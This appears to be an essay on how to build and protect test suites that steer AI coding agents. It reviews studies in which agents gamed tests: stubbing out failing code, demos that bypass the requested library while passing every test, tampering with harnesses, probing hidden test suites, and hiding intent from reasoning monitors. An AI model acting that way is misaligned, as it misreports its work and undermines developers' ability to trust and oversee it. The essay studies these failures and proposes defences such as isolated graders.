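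Ordinary mistakes could produce the main findings without any gaming. Suppose two agents pass all of the single-feature tests. Any two features work together with a probability of 95% in the stronger agent's program and 85% in the weaker agent's. If a held-out test uses three features, it depends on three pairs, so the stronger agent passes 0.95³ or 86% of such tests. A test that uses six features depends on 15 pairs, and the agent passes only 46%. The gaps would be:

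| | Tests of three features | Tests of six features |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 14 points | 54 points |
| Weaker agent | 39 points | 91 points |

The weaker agent has the larger gap, and the gap grows if tests of larger programs combine more features. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the calculation shows that neither pattern is evidence of reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench's compiler tests on Carlini's C compiler, which agents had written without seeing those tests and so without any chance to game them. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the extra failures involved invalid C programs that the compiler accepted, a weakness that Shape of Code had noticed and that SpecBench's visible tests don't check for. Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that reward hacking persists even under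 continuous human supervision, but by Carlini's account the agents weren't supervised that way. A simpler explanation is that the two suites test different things. This can't explain every gap, since agents that did work with the visible tests had a median gap of 55 points on the same task.

The SWE-bench studies also support the ordinary explanation. Agents don't see SWE-bench's tests while they work, so they can't tailor their code to the tests unless they remember them from training, yet many of their accepted patches are wrong. Weaker agents seem to do worse here too. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the two agents that used Claude 4.5 Opus lost 4.2 points each, and the other eight lost between 6.0 and 9.0. The small model that Zhang and colleagues studied didn't see the tests either.

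A third test suite would help to separate the two explanations. It would contain new tests of single features, similar to the visible ones but hidden from the agent. The gap then splits into two parts:

gap = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − combined)

If a program passes 100% of the visible tests, 95% of new single-feature tests and 60% of tests that combine features, then 5 points of the 40-point gap between the visible and combined tests come from fitting the particular tests it saw, and 35 come from combining features. For a lookup table, the whole gap would come from fitting the visible tests. SpecBench has no suite of new single-feature tests to separate the two.

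Another useful experiment would be to have some agents work from the specification alone. If they passed more held-out tests than agents with visible tests, the visible tests would be making the agents' software worse. After either experiment, someone would still need to read the code and the session record to judge whether an agent meant to cheat.

The closest existing comparison is in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), where a model wrote both a patch and a test for each bug report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test at first, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's held-out tests. When a patch failed its generated test, the model could revise either one. This produced another 22 passes, of which 14 failed the held-out tests. In total, 25.5% of all the patches that passed their generated tests failed the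 held-out ones.

The first attempt had failed in these 22 cases, so they were probably harder, and the result may not show that the model was fitting code to the test. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 patches that newly passed it failed the held-out tests. So the model could write an incorrect patch that passed the test without seeing the test. However, the revisions broke two patches that had been correct, which suggests that revising code to pass a test can do some harm. These numbers are small and come from older models.

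The cause hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to use the software, because in either case the visible tests all pass and the user gets the wrong number of people in Sales. It does matter when the developer tries to fix the problem. An agent that overlooked a combination of features may get it right once it has a visible test for it, as in SpecBench's database task, while an agent that stores answers can add the new ones to its table. Held-out tests that combine features can catch both problems.

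## Building a test suite strong enough to steer by

Every new test needs a correct answer to compare against, and the source of that answer, the test oracle, determines which mistakes the test can catch. The refund function can illustrate most kinds of oracle. Suppose the shop has now written down its whole rule, which gives customers a full refund up to day 30, half the price up to day 90, and nothing after that.

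### Where correct answers come from

The simplest oracle is a person who works out the answer for one input:

- `refund(5000, 30)` should give 5000

Someone who knows the shop can write an example for day 400 even when no document covers it. But each example checks only one input, and people miscount, like the test-writer who thought day 30 was late.

A *conformance suite* is a large set of examples that the maintainers of a standard, or of a widely used program, publish for anyone who builds a compatible one. A suite for the data format JSON might include this test:

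- parsing `[1,]` should give an error, because JSON forbids a comma after the last item

Many developers have run and corrected the well-known test suites, so the expected results in them are usually more reliable than those one person works out. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is meant to replace the older Node.js, so its developers run Node's tests on every change. The notes on version 1.4 (Bun, 2026) list 403 passes out of 415 for the module that handles web requests, but 22 out of 110 for the debugging module. But a suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and still miscompiled random programs.

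With a reference implementation, the harness can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Carlini's use of GCC relied on the same idea. If the shop's old till still works, one test covers thousands of inputs:

- for 10,000 random prices and days, `refund(price, days)` should equal `old_till(price, days)`

This would reveal the 90-day rule even if nobody had written it down, because the old till applies it. It would also preserve the old till's mistakes, so a person has to decide which program is right when they disagree. Sometimes the reference is the faulty program. Prisma, a company whose hosting service runs on Bun, reports that when the same script ran on an old and a new version, memory use on the old one passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds and kept growing. On the new one, it peaked at roughly 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds.

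A *property* is a statement that must hold for every input, so the harness can generate inputs at random without knowing the exact answers:

- the refund is never negative and never more than the price
- waiting another day never increases the refund
- on any given day, a dearer item never gets a smaller refund than a cheaper one

The last property quickly exposes the program that halves prices above 6000 cents, because it refunds 5000 for a 5000-cent item and 3500 for a 7000-cent one. The lookup table would almost certainly pass, because the test generator is unlikely to generate one of its three stored inputs. A program that always returns 0 satisfies every property on the list, so the test suite also needs some worked examples.

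A *formal specification* states the rule precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that the program follows it:

> For all whole numbers `price` and `days`, zero or more:
>
> if `days` ≤ 30, then `refund` = `price`
>
> if 30 < `days` ≤ 90, then 2 × `refund` = `price`
>
> if `days` > 90, then `refund` = 0

A completed proof covers every input, which no number of tests can do for a function like this. The proof would fail here because 1999 cents can't be halved in whole cents. All the earlier examples used even prices, so nobody had noticed that the shop needs a rounding rule. If the shop rounds refunds down, the middle condition becomes 2 × `refund` ≤ `price` ≤ 2 × `refund` + 1.

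A proof can't find a rule that is missing from the specification, and the translation from ordinary language can go wrong, as it did in some of SpecGuard's proofs. *SpecGuardBench* notes that formal benchmarks also need both the code and the specification to be in a verification language. This restricts them to standalone functions and excludes real projects with their dependencies. But a developer can also check such conditions in an ordinary test, while the program runs. Of the benchmark's 291 requirements from Python projects, 143 were conditions on a function's return value, like the ones above.

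### An existing program as the specification

Bun's history shows how much agents can do when they have both an old program and a large test suite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and many of Bun's bugs were mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once, and the translation cost about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge of the model.

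He asked for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, so the old program's behaviour could settle nearly any question about what the new one should do. The same tests could check both versions because they are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks.

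Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others checked the translation against the original for mistakes, and a fourth applied their corrections. The agents handled the remaining files the same way.

The first complete version didn't work, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions, and a few hours later they had stopped doing this. Unlike Carlini's agents, these had someone reading their output on most days.

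Once the program ran, the tests guided the repairs. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had checked by hand that the tests were actually running. He reports that no test was skipped or deleted.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's count doesn't rule that out, since an edited test is neither skipped nor deleted. But some edits would have been reasonable. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

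By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line checked a condition and updated a list. Rust removes this kind of check from the *release build*, the version that users get, and this removed the update too. The feature worked in the developers' debug build but broke for users. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test exceeded the new limit, although real projects did.

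Nineteen regressions is a small number for about a million lines of new code, but Sumner counted only those found by then, about six weeks before the first stable release. However, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the new version was already in wide use.

Before the port, the team already tested the functions that Bun provides to JavaScript programs by *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program generated inputs and looks for failures such as crashes. The team has since begun fuzzing every parser in Bun, and 100 billion runs have led to around 15 fixes. The October release also includes a port of a TypeScript type checker, and Sumner reports in *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) that the ported checker passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

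### Counting the faults a suite can find

A developer of new software usually has no such suite to inherit, and needs some way to tell whether a new one is any good. One way is to break the program on purpose. A person or a tool makes many copies of a correct program, puts a small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is a *mutant*, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects:

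mutation score = mutants detected ÷ mutants introduced

A suite that detects 44 of 74 mutants has a mutation score of 59.5%. The other 30 faults could enter the program without any test failing.

*Line coverage* is a more familiar measure. It is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and it takes only one run of the suite to calculate. Here is the refund function, where `//` divides and rounds down:

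```
if days <= 30: return price
if days <= 90: return price // 2
return 0
```

Three tests, for days 10, 45 and 100, run every line, so line coverage is 100%. The table shows how those tests do on four mutants, and what happens when the developer adds tests for days 30 and 90:

| Fault introduced | Days 10, 45, 100 | Days 30 and 90 added |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund ends a day early (`days < 30`) | missed | detected |
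| Half refund ends on day 60 | missed | detected |
| Pays a quarter instead of half | detected | detected |
| Pays the full price after day 90 | detected | detected |
| Mutation score | 50% | 100% |

Line coverage is the same in both columns, so it doesn't show that the second suite is better. It would stay at 100% even if the tests ran the function without checking the result.

A test can run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. One application in *TestSuiteBench* writes scripts for several command shells, and one of its mutants writes a Zsh script when the user asks for an Elvish one. Claude Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't check a line they never run.

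Mutation scores depend on the choice of mutants. Changing `days <= 30` to `days < 31` has no effect when days are whole numbers, so no test can detect that mutant, and a score that includes it can't reach 100%. Mutants that crash immediately inflate the score because they are easy to detect. Mutating the original refund program couldn't have revealed the missing 90-day rule, because the program contained no code for that rule.

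### How good agents' tests are

*TestSuiteBench* measures whether agents can write a whole test suite from a specification. It covers 165 command-line applications, each with a detailed specification that is typically about 5,600 words long. Each application also has an average of 74 mutants, each of which breaks one requirement. Six agents received only the specification and had up to six hours to write the tests. A test was valid if the original application passed it, and only valid tests counted towards the mutation score. In a separate task, the agents built the applications from the same specifications.

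| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, the agents' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, and the paper concludes that agents can build software they cannot verify. This comparison between building and verifying is indirect, because most mutants are closer to correct than even the best agent-built programs. Of the mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test in suites that typically have 679, while the best agent-built programs fail about 7% of the tests. A suite that misses half the mutants might therefore still catch many of the mistakes agents make.

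When Sol could also run the original application, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about the right answers doesn't seem to explain the weak scores. Sol mainly wrote too few tests, about a fifth as many as the reference suites contain, and left out combinations of inputs. For instance, one specification allows a search command to take several files. Sol's test supplied only one, so it missed a mutant that ignores the second file. Opus tested two files and detected the fault.

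More reasoning effort helps somewhat. Sol's score rose from 31.3% on the low reasoning setting to 46.5% on a very high one, at about five times the cost. Combining the suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini raised the share of detected mutants only from 54% to 59%, so the three agents' tests mostly miss the same mutants.

A good specification matters more. When the team replaced the detailed specification with the developers' documentation for 30 applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Some of the mutants presumably break requirements that the documentation never mentions and that no test-writer could have anticipated.

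*SpecGuardBench* examines the opposite mistake as well. For each of its 291 requirements, an agent sees the code of a reference implementation and writes checks along with inputs to try them on. The researchers then run the checks on a program that breaks the requirement and on others that satisfy it. They call the checks *faithful* if they reject the first and accept all the others. The last column of the table shows *edge coverage*, the share of possible steps from one piece of the relevant code to the next that the agent's inputs exercise:

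| Model | Fault detected | False alarm | Faithful | Edge coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 75.1% |

Sol found clearly more faults than GLM but also raised more false alarms, so the two were about equal overall. Coverage is again a poor guide to test quality, since DeepSeek's inputs exercised slightly more code than Opus's but its checks were less reliable.

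The false alarms came from checks that demand more than the requirement does. They are somewhat less serious than they seem, because each of the researchers' alternative programs satisfies the requirement under test but breaks a neighbouring one, so a developer would want some test to reject it. On a sample of 100 tasks, the agents' checks rejected the fully correct program in 0% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 23% for false alarms overall. Even so, a check that fails for the wrong reason can lead an unattended agent to try to fix code that already works.

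A second experiment on those 100 tasks had more worrying results. The agents were given the faulty program as the reference, without being told it was faulty, and were told to follow the specification. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and the checks rejected the correct program in 12% to 41% of cases. Opus detected the fault in 33% of tasks, down from 66%. When its checks rejected the faulty program, Opus usually assumed that the checks were wrong. An agent that writes tests for its own finished code is in much the same position, and may write tests that confirm its mistakes.

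### Writing the tests first

In *test-first development*, the programmer writes a test for each new behaviour, watches it fail, and then writes the code that makes it pass. The *SpecGuardBench* result supports this order, because a test written first can't be based on mistakes in code that doesn't exist yet. The evidence is indirect, since nobody in that experiment worked test-first.

Telling agents to write tests has had little measurable effect on small repairs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Left to itself, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these are different models, the team also changed the instructions for four of them:

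| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved | Input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 359 → 359 | up 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 371 → 366 | down 4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no test files | 317 → 304 | down 49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no test files | 300 → 291 | down 33% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. The two models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse, and the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about six percentage points. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

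The effect may be small partly because many of these "tests" check very little. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5's test files averaged 20 statements that print a value and five that compare a value with an expected one. Printing helps an agent understand the code, but it won't make a test fail if someone later breaks the program. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests. Lasting tests matter more for a new program that agents develop over many sessions, and a benchmark of single repairs can't measure that benefit.

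The experiment also doesn't show whether agents should write tests before code. In the original runs, agents that wrote tests started on them about 40% of the way through, on average. Agents given the new instructions were asked to write a test file, but could do so after writing the code.

An agent that works test-first may build the wrong thing if the test is poor. *REAgent* (2026) checked tests that models had written from bug reports. A test counted as correct if it reproduced the bug in the old code, it passed with the human fix, and tests of existing behaviour still passed. Only 13% of the tests that models wrote directly met this standard, compared with 23% to 46% of those written with the paper's more elaborate method. The paper reports that even imperfect tests improve repairs substantially, but Ahmed and colleagues found that most of the patches that passed only after revision were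 wrong. It therefore seems best to write the tests first and validate them before the agent relies on them.

### A method for building the suite

The following order puts checks on the tests before the long agent run. Most steps have some support in the experiments above, but none of those experiments included the whole sequence.

1. Number the requirements in the specification and write at least one test for each. If an agent writes the tests, use a separate session that can't see the program's code.
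2. Choose an oracle for each requirement. Start with a conformance suite or an old program if there is one. Otherwise, work out examples on both sides of every limit (days 30 and 31, days 90 and 91) and add properties for the inputs in between.
3. Vary the inputs. Use two files as well as one, an odd number of bytes, and as much data as a real project would have. Tests that combine features belong here too.
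4. Run the suite on correct programs with different designs. If none exists yet, have two agents build small versions independently from the specification. Where a test passes on one and fails on the other, look up the answer in the specification. If both fail, suspect the test.
5. Run the suite on deliberately wrong programs. A program that always returns 0 and a lookup table of the expected answers take minutes to write. Then have an agent break one requirement at a time, and add a test for each fault that the suite misses.
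6. Turn every failure that people observe later into a test. Reduce it to the smallest input that still fails, and work out the correct answer before anyone changes the code, since Regehr's agent once tried to fix a bug that existed only in the test. Confirm that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new.
7. Run the whole suite on the release build as well as the debug build.

In the fifth step, the agent should break the logic behind a requirement. *TestSuiteBench* describes a mutant of a tool for managing website addresses. The mutant failed only when given the exact three addresses in the reference test, so a suite could miss it and still test the requirement well. Telling the agent to change the logic produced a more useful mutant, which kept only the first of any three addresses.

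It also helps to set some mutants aside. Suppose a developer has 74 and uses 50 of them to improve the suite until it detects all 50. The suite now scores 100% on those, but only because the developer wrote tests for them. If it detects 14 of the remaining 24, it scores about 58% on unfamiliar faults, which is a better estimate of what share of the agent's future mistakes it will catch.

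## What the agent may see and change of its own tests

Once developers have a good test suite, they have to decide how much access to give the agent. They can let the agent edit the tests, only read them, only run them and see the results, or do none of these. More access gives the agent more guidance, but also more ways to pass the tests without building what the developer wants.

| Access | What the agent can learn | What can go wrong |
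|---|---|---|
| Edit | Every input and expected value | It changes a test so that wrong code passes |
| Read | Every input and expected value | It writes code that works only for those inputs |
| Run | Which tests fail, and perhaps their names | It builds only what the tests exercise |
| None | Only what the specification contains | It never discovers its mistakes, or misses a name that the tests require |

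An agent that can edit the tests can usually also read and run them, so it can fail in those ways too. But in an ordinary project, the tests have to change when the intended behaviour does, and an agent should be able to add its own. Read-only tests at least avoid the drop in performance that hidden tests caused in ImpossibleBench.

It also matters whether a technical barrier or only an instruction limits the agent's access. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents improve a program using a scorer they can run but can't edit. The data they receive contains the correct answers, and only the instructions forbid using them directly.

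### A library that nobody used

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, compared agents that could run the tests with agents that had no tests. The task was to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of ready-made parts for web pages. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for the web framework React, and it lets users sort and select rows, resize columns and navigate by keyboard. The agents had to recreate it for a different framework, Angular, as a *library*, which is code that other programmers can import into their own applications. The instructions explicitly called for reusable building blocks and ruled out a single large demo.

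The React version was the reference implementation, so the specification left little open to interpretation. The 222 tests operate a table in a browser and check that it behaves like the React version, which passes all of them. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests run against a *demo*, a small web application that shows the table. Agents had to build the demo as well before they could use the tests.

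The coding agent was GitHub Copilot CLI, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as its model. Each model did three runs without the tests and three in which it could run them and was told to treat them as an aid rather than the goal. In three more runs, the instructions left out this warning and some other guidance. The agents could never read the tests and saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

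| Model and access | Tests passed, of 222 | Features that bypassed the library, of four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | no demo |
| Claude, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | no demo |
| GPT, tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, no demo |
| GPT, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

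The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In the other eleven runs with access, the agents passed nearly all the tests. In the runs without access, they built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote their own tests, but these didn't operate the table in a browser as a user would.

The last column comes from an audit of the code. Ma and colleagues located the code that implements sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation, and checked whether the demo calls the library for each feature. In seven of the eleven runs, the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature, with 20 such cases in total. In 12 of them, the library contained working code for the feature, but the demo had its own copy and never called the library's. In the other eight, the library had no working code for the feature.

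In one run, a GPT agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, and its code passed 221 tests. Its final message still listed reusable table parts among the things it had built. In another run, the agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. One GPT run and one Claude run had passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, the Claude version passed only 17, but the GPT version still passed all 29, so the library had contributed nothing to its passes. Disabling any of the 12 pieces of unused code did not change the results, while disabling library code that the demo did call made tests fail in all three cases they tried.

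A developer can do the same check in minutes by disabling the feature they asked for and confirming that tests fail. This is a crude form of mutation testing that removes the whole feature instead of changing a single condition.

### Was the harness to blame?

The experiment is small, with one task and three runs per combination. Claude bypassed the library in two of the three runs without the warning and none of the three with it. If the warning had no effect, there would still be a one-in-five chance that both bypasses occurred in the runs without it. Ma and colleagues claim to have shown only that this failure happens, not how common it is.

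A more serious objection is that the tests ran against the demo and never imported the library. A harness with its own demo, built on the agent's library, would have failed every run in which the library lacked a feature. The researchers built something like this for the agents that worked without tests. Those agents had delivered no demo to run the tests on, so the researchers wrote one for each of the six libraries, at 1,240 to 3,392 lines each. Each library needed its own demo because the agents had organised their libraries differently. The demos were also easy to get wrong. One at first contained navigation code that the library lacked, and removing it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

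A developer could avoid much of this work by specifying how other programs call the library. The task already specified this for the visible parts of the table, but left the code that handles sorting and selection up to the agent.

The hand-written demos also weaken the comparison between the groups. The researchers wrote these demos to call the library, so the runs without tests were bound to end with the library in use, whatever the agents' habits were.

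Ma and colleagues reply that programmers routinely test such libraries through a demo, so a capable agent should know that the demo has to use the library. The instructions also asked for a reusable library, so the agents were at fault. But the tests produced a false pass by accepting work that lacked the main thing the client wanted, and a developer can change a harness more easily than a model's habits. The experiment can't show whether agents facing a better harness would have built complete libraries or neglected something else.

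Claude still neglected some work in runs that produced a sound library. Without access to the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run and included the file needed to publish the library. With access, it did neither, even in the four runs where the demo used the library throughout. Those four runs were still the best of the 18, with a perfect score and a working library. The runs with access also took much longer, 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work that the failing tests prompted.

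### Telling agents that passing means acceptance

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives stronger evidence that wording matters. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that the instructions forbade. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote such code in 4 of 68 cases, and in 30 of 68 when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The agents in the first group believed they were in a team and those in the second worked alone, but in another experiment, agents working alone without the added sentence cheated only 7% of the time. A developer could easily write such a sentence into the prompt of an unattended loop.

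Agents that share a repository can also see each other's shortcuts. In Vaid's team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced later cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Developers should therefore also remove rejected shortcuts from the files that other agents read.

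Models differ greatly in this respect. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a test accepted a cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. The rates for the other models are probably much lower in projects with correct tests, because a model can pass them without cheating.

### Monitoring what the agent does

Limiting access to the tests doesn't stop an agent from finding the answer elsewhere. The solutions to the training tasks in *The Verification Horizon* usually exist somewhere online, because the tasks come from public projects. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from each project's history and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Overfitting to the visible tests was only one of the seven behaviours that its automated review looked for in Qwen-Turbo's runs:

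| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test harness or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
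| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two behaviours that involve finding someone else's fix were associated with a higher success rate, and for outside searches the difference was small. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that cleaning the environment had removed much of the benefit of the other five. That is plausible, but there were no runs in the uncleaned environment to compare against.

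The shares also overstate how often the agents cheated. Programmers search a project's history for many good reasons. The team's examples of test tampering include an agent that added a test file to the project to reproduce a bug, after noting that it shouldn't modify the existing tests.

Some tasks need the network, so the team added a monitor to training. It records the agent's commands, network use, file edits and searches of the history, and compares them with a list of patterns that suggest a shortcut. If a run matches one of these patterns, the model gets a lower reward. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs and adds any new kinds of shortcut to the list.

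The team compared versions of Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. These are the averages, where the last row is the sum of the other two:

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

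A developer who looked only at the total would choose the model trained without the monitor, although over 40% of its passes involved a detected shortcut.

The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% is less certain than it looks because the monitor used in training also measured the result. The model may partly have learned to take shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, and those would count as legitimate passes. Vaid mentions an earlier experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept cheating and concealed their intent. The Qwen Team's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, and the regular updates should help. An independent review of the passes counted as legitimate would show whether the model is still taking shortcuts.

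### Hidden scoring on very long tasks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents much longer jobs, such as writing a C compiler, rebuilding the cluster-management software Kubernetes in Rust, or making a working copy of the chat service Slack. They estimate that each of the 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and they gave the agents 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task five times, for 1,300 runs in total, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

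Most of the tasks have visible tests for the agent to use while it works and stricter hidden ones for the final score. Desai and colleagues argue that if all the tests were hidden, the instructions would have to be unnaturally detailed to replace the feedback that engineers normally get.

After the runs, a model reviewed the agents' actions, the submitted work and the verifier's output. In 179 runs (13.8%), the agent did something that looked like the start of a shortcut, such as probing the verifier. In 132 of these, the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The bypass rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

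The verifiers gave no credit for any of the 132. Before release, the designers had confirmed that a reference solution passed each task and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also had agents search for ways to pass without doing the work, and fixed 12 loopholes found this way. For many tasks, the hidden tests and reference outputs stay out of the agent's environment until scoring. A task's verifier may also check that the tests and tools are unchanged, or that the program isn't passing its work to the software it is supposed to replace. If either check fails, the score is zero, however many tests passed.

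This is encouraging, but the 132 bypasses are only those the review caught. A shortcut that got past both the verifier and the reviewing model would count as honest work, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They describe the defences as tripwires that make cheating take more work. That matters because the attempted shortcuts used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest runs on the same task.

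### One model, three time horizons

A model that cheats also makes its own abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) got three very different values for GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
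| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the values differ. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It succeeds honestly in 4, passes by cheating in 8 and fails in 8. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. If METR discards the cheating, the rate is 4 out of 12, or 33%. If cheating counts as success, it is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and only then does the model's time horizon reach 30 hours. With *h* honest successes, *c* cheating passes and *f* failures, the three rates always come in this order:

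*h* / (*h* + *c* + *f*) ≤ *h* / (*h* + *f*) ≤ (*h* + *c*) / (*h* + *c* + *f*)

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, so it was not a neutral choice. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This could underestimate what the model can do, since it may cheat on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities, and says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

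The choice is simpler for a developer who needs working software, because a program that passes the tests by cheating is of no use to them and should count as a failure.

### Separating the verifier from the agent

The most important protection is to grade the work somewhere the agent has never been. The agent can then have its own copy of the visible tests and even edit it, because that copy has no influence on the final result. Grading could work like this:

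1. Start a fresh container with the original tools, settings and tests.
2. Copy in only the files that the agent was supposed to write.
3. Build the program from those files. If the client asked for a library, install it in an application that the agent didn't write.
4. Run the visible tests and the held-out tests.
5. Return the results of the visible tests to the agent and keep the rest.

If the agent has changed an existing test, a person or a second agent can review the change separately and add it to the original tests if the intended behaviour has changed.

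A clean copy alone isn't enough, because the submitted program runs during grading and could interfere with the harness. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to obtain information about a hidden test suite. The harness should therefore run in a separate container that the program can't read or write, and it should send back only what the agent needs. Checking that the tests and tools are unchanged, as SWE-Marathon does, adds further protection.

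When an agent works on an old version of a project, the git history must not contain later changes, because they may include the fix. New software has no later changes to hide, but if a developer commits the held-out tests by mistake and then deletes them, the agent can still recover them from the history. The tests should be in a separate repository from the start.

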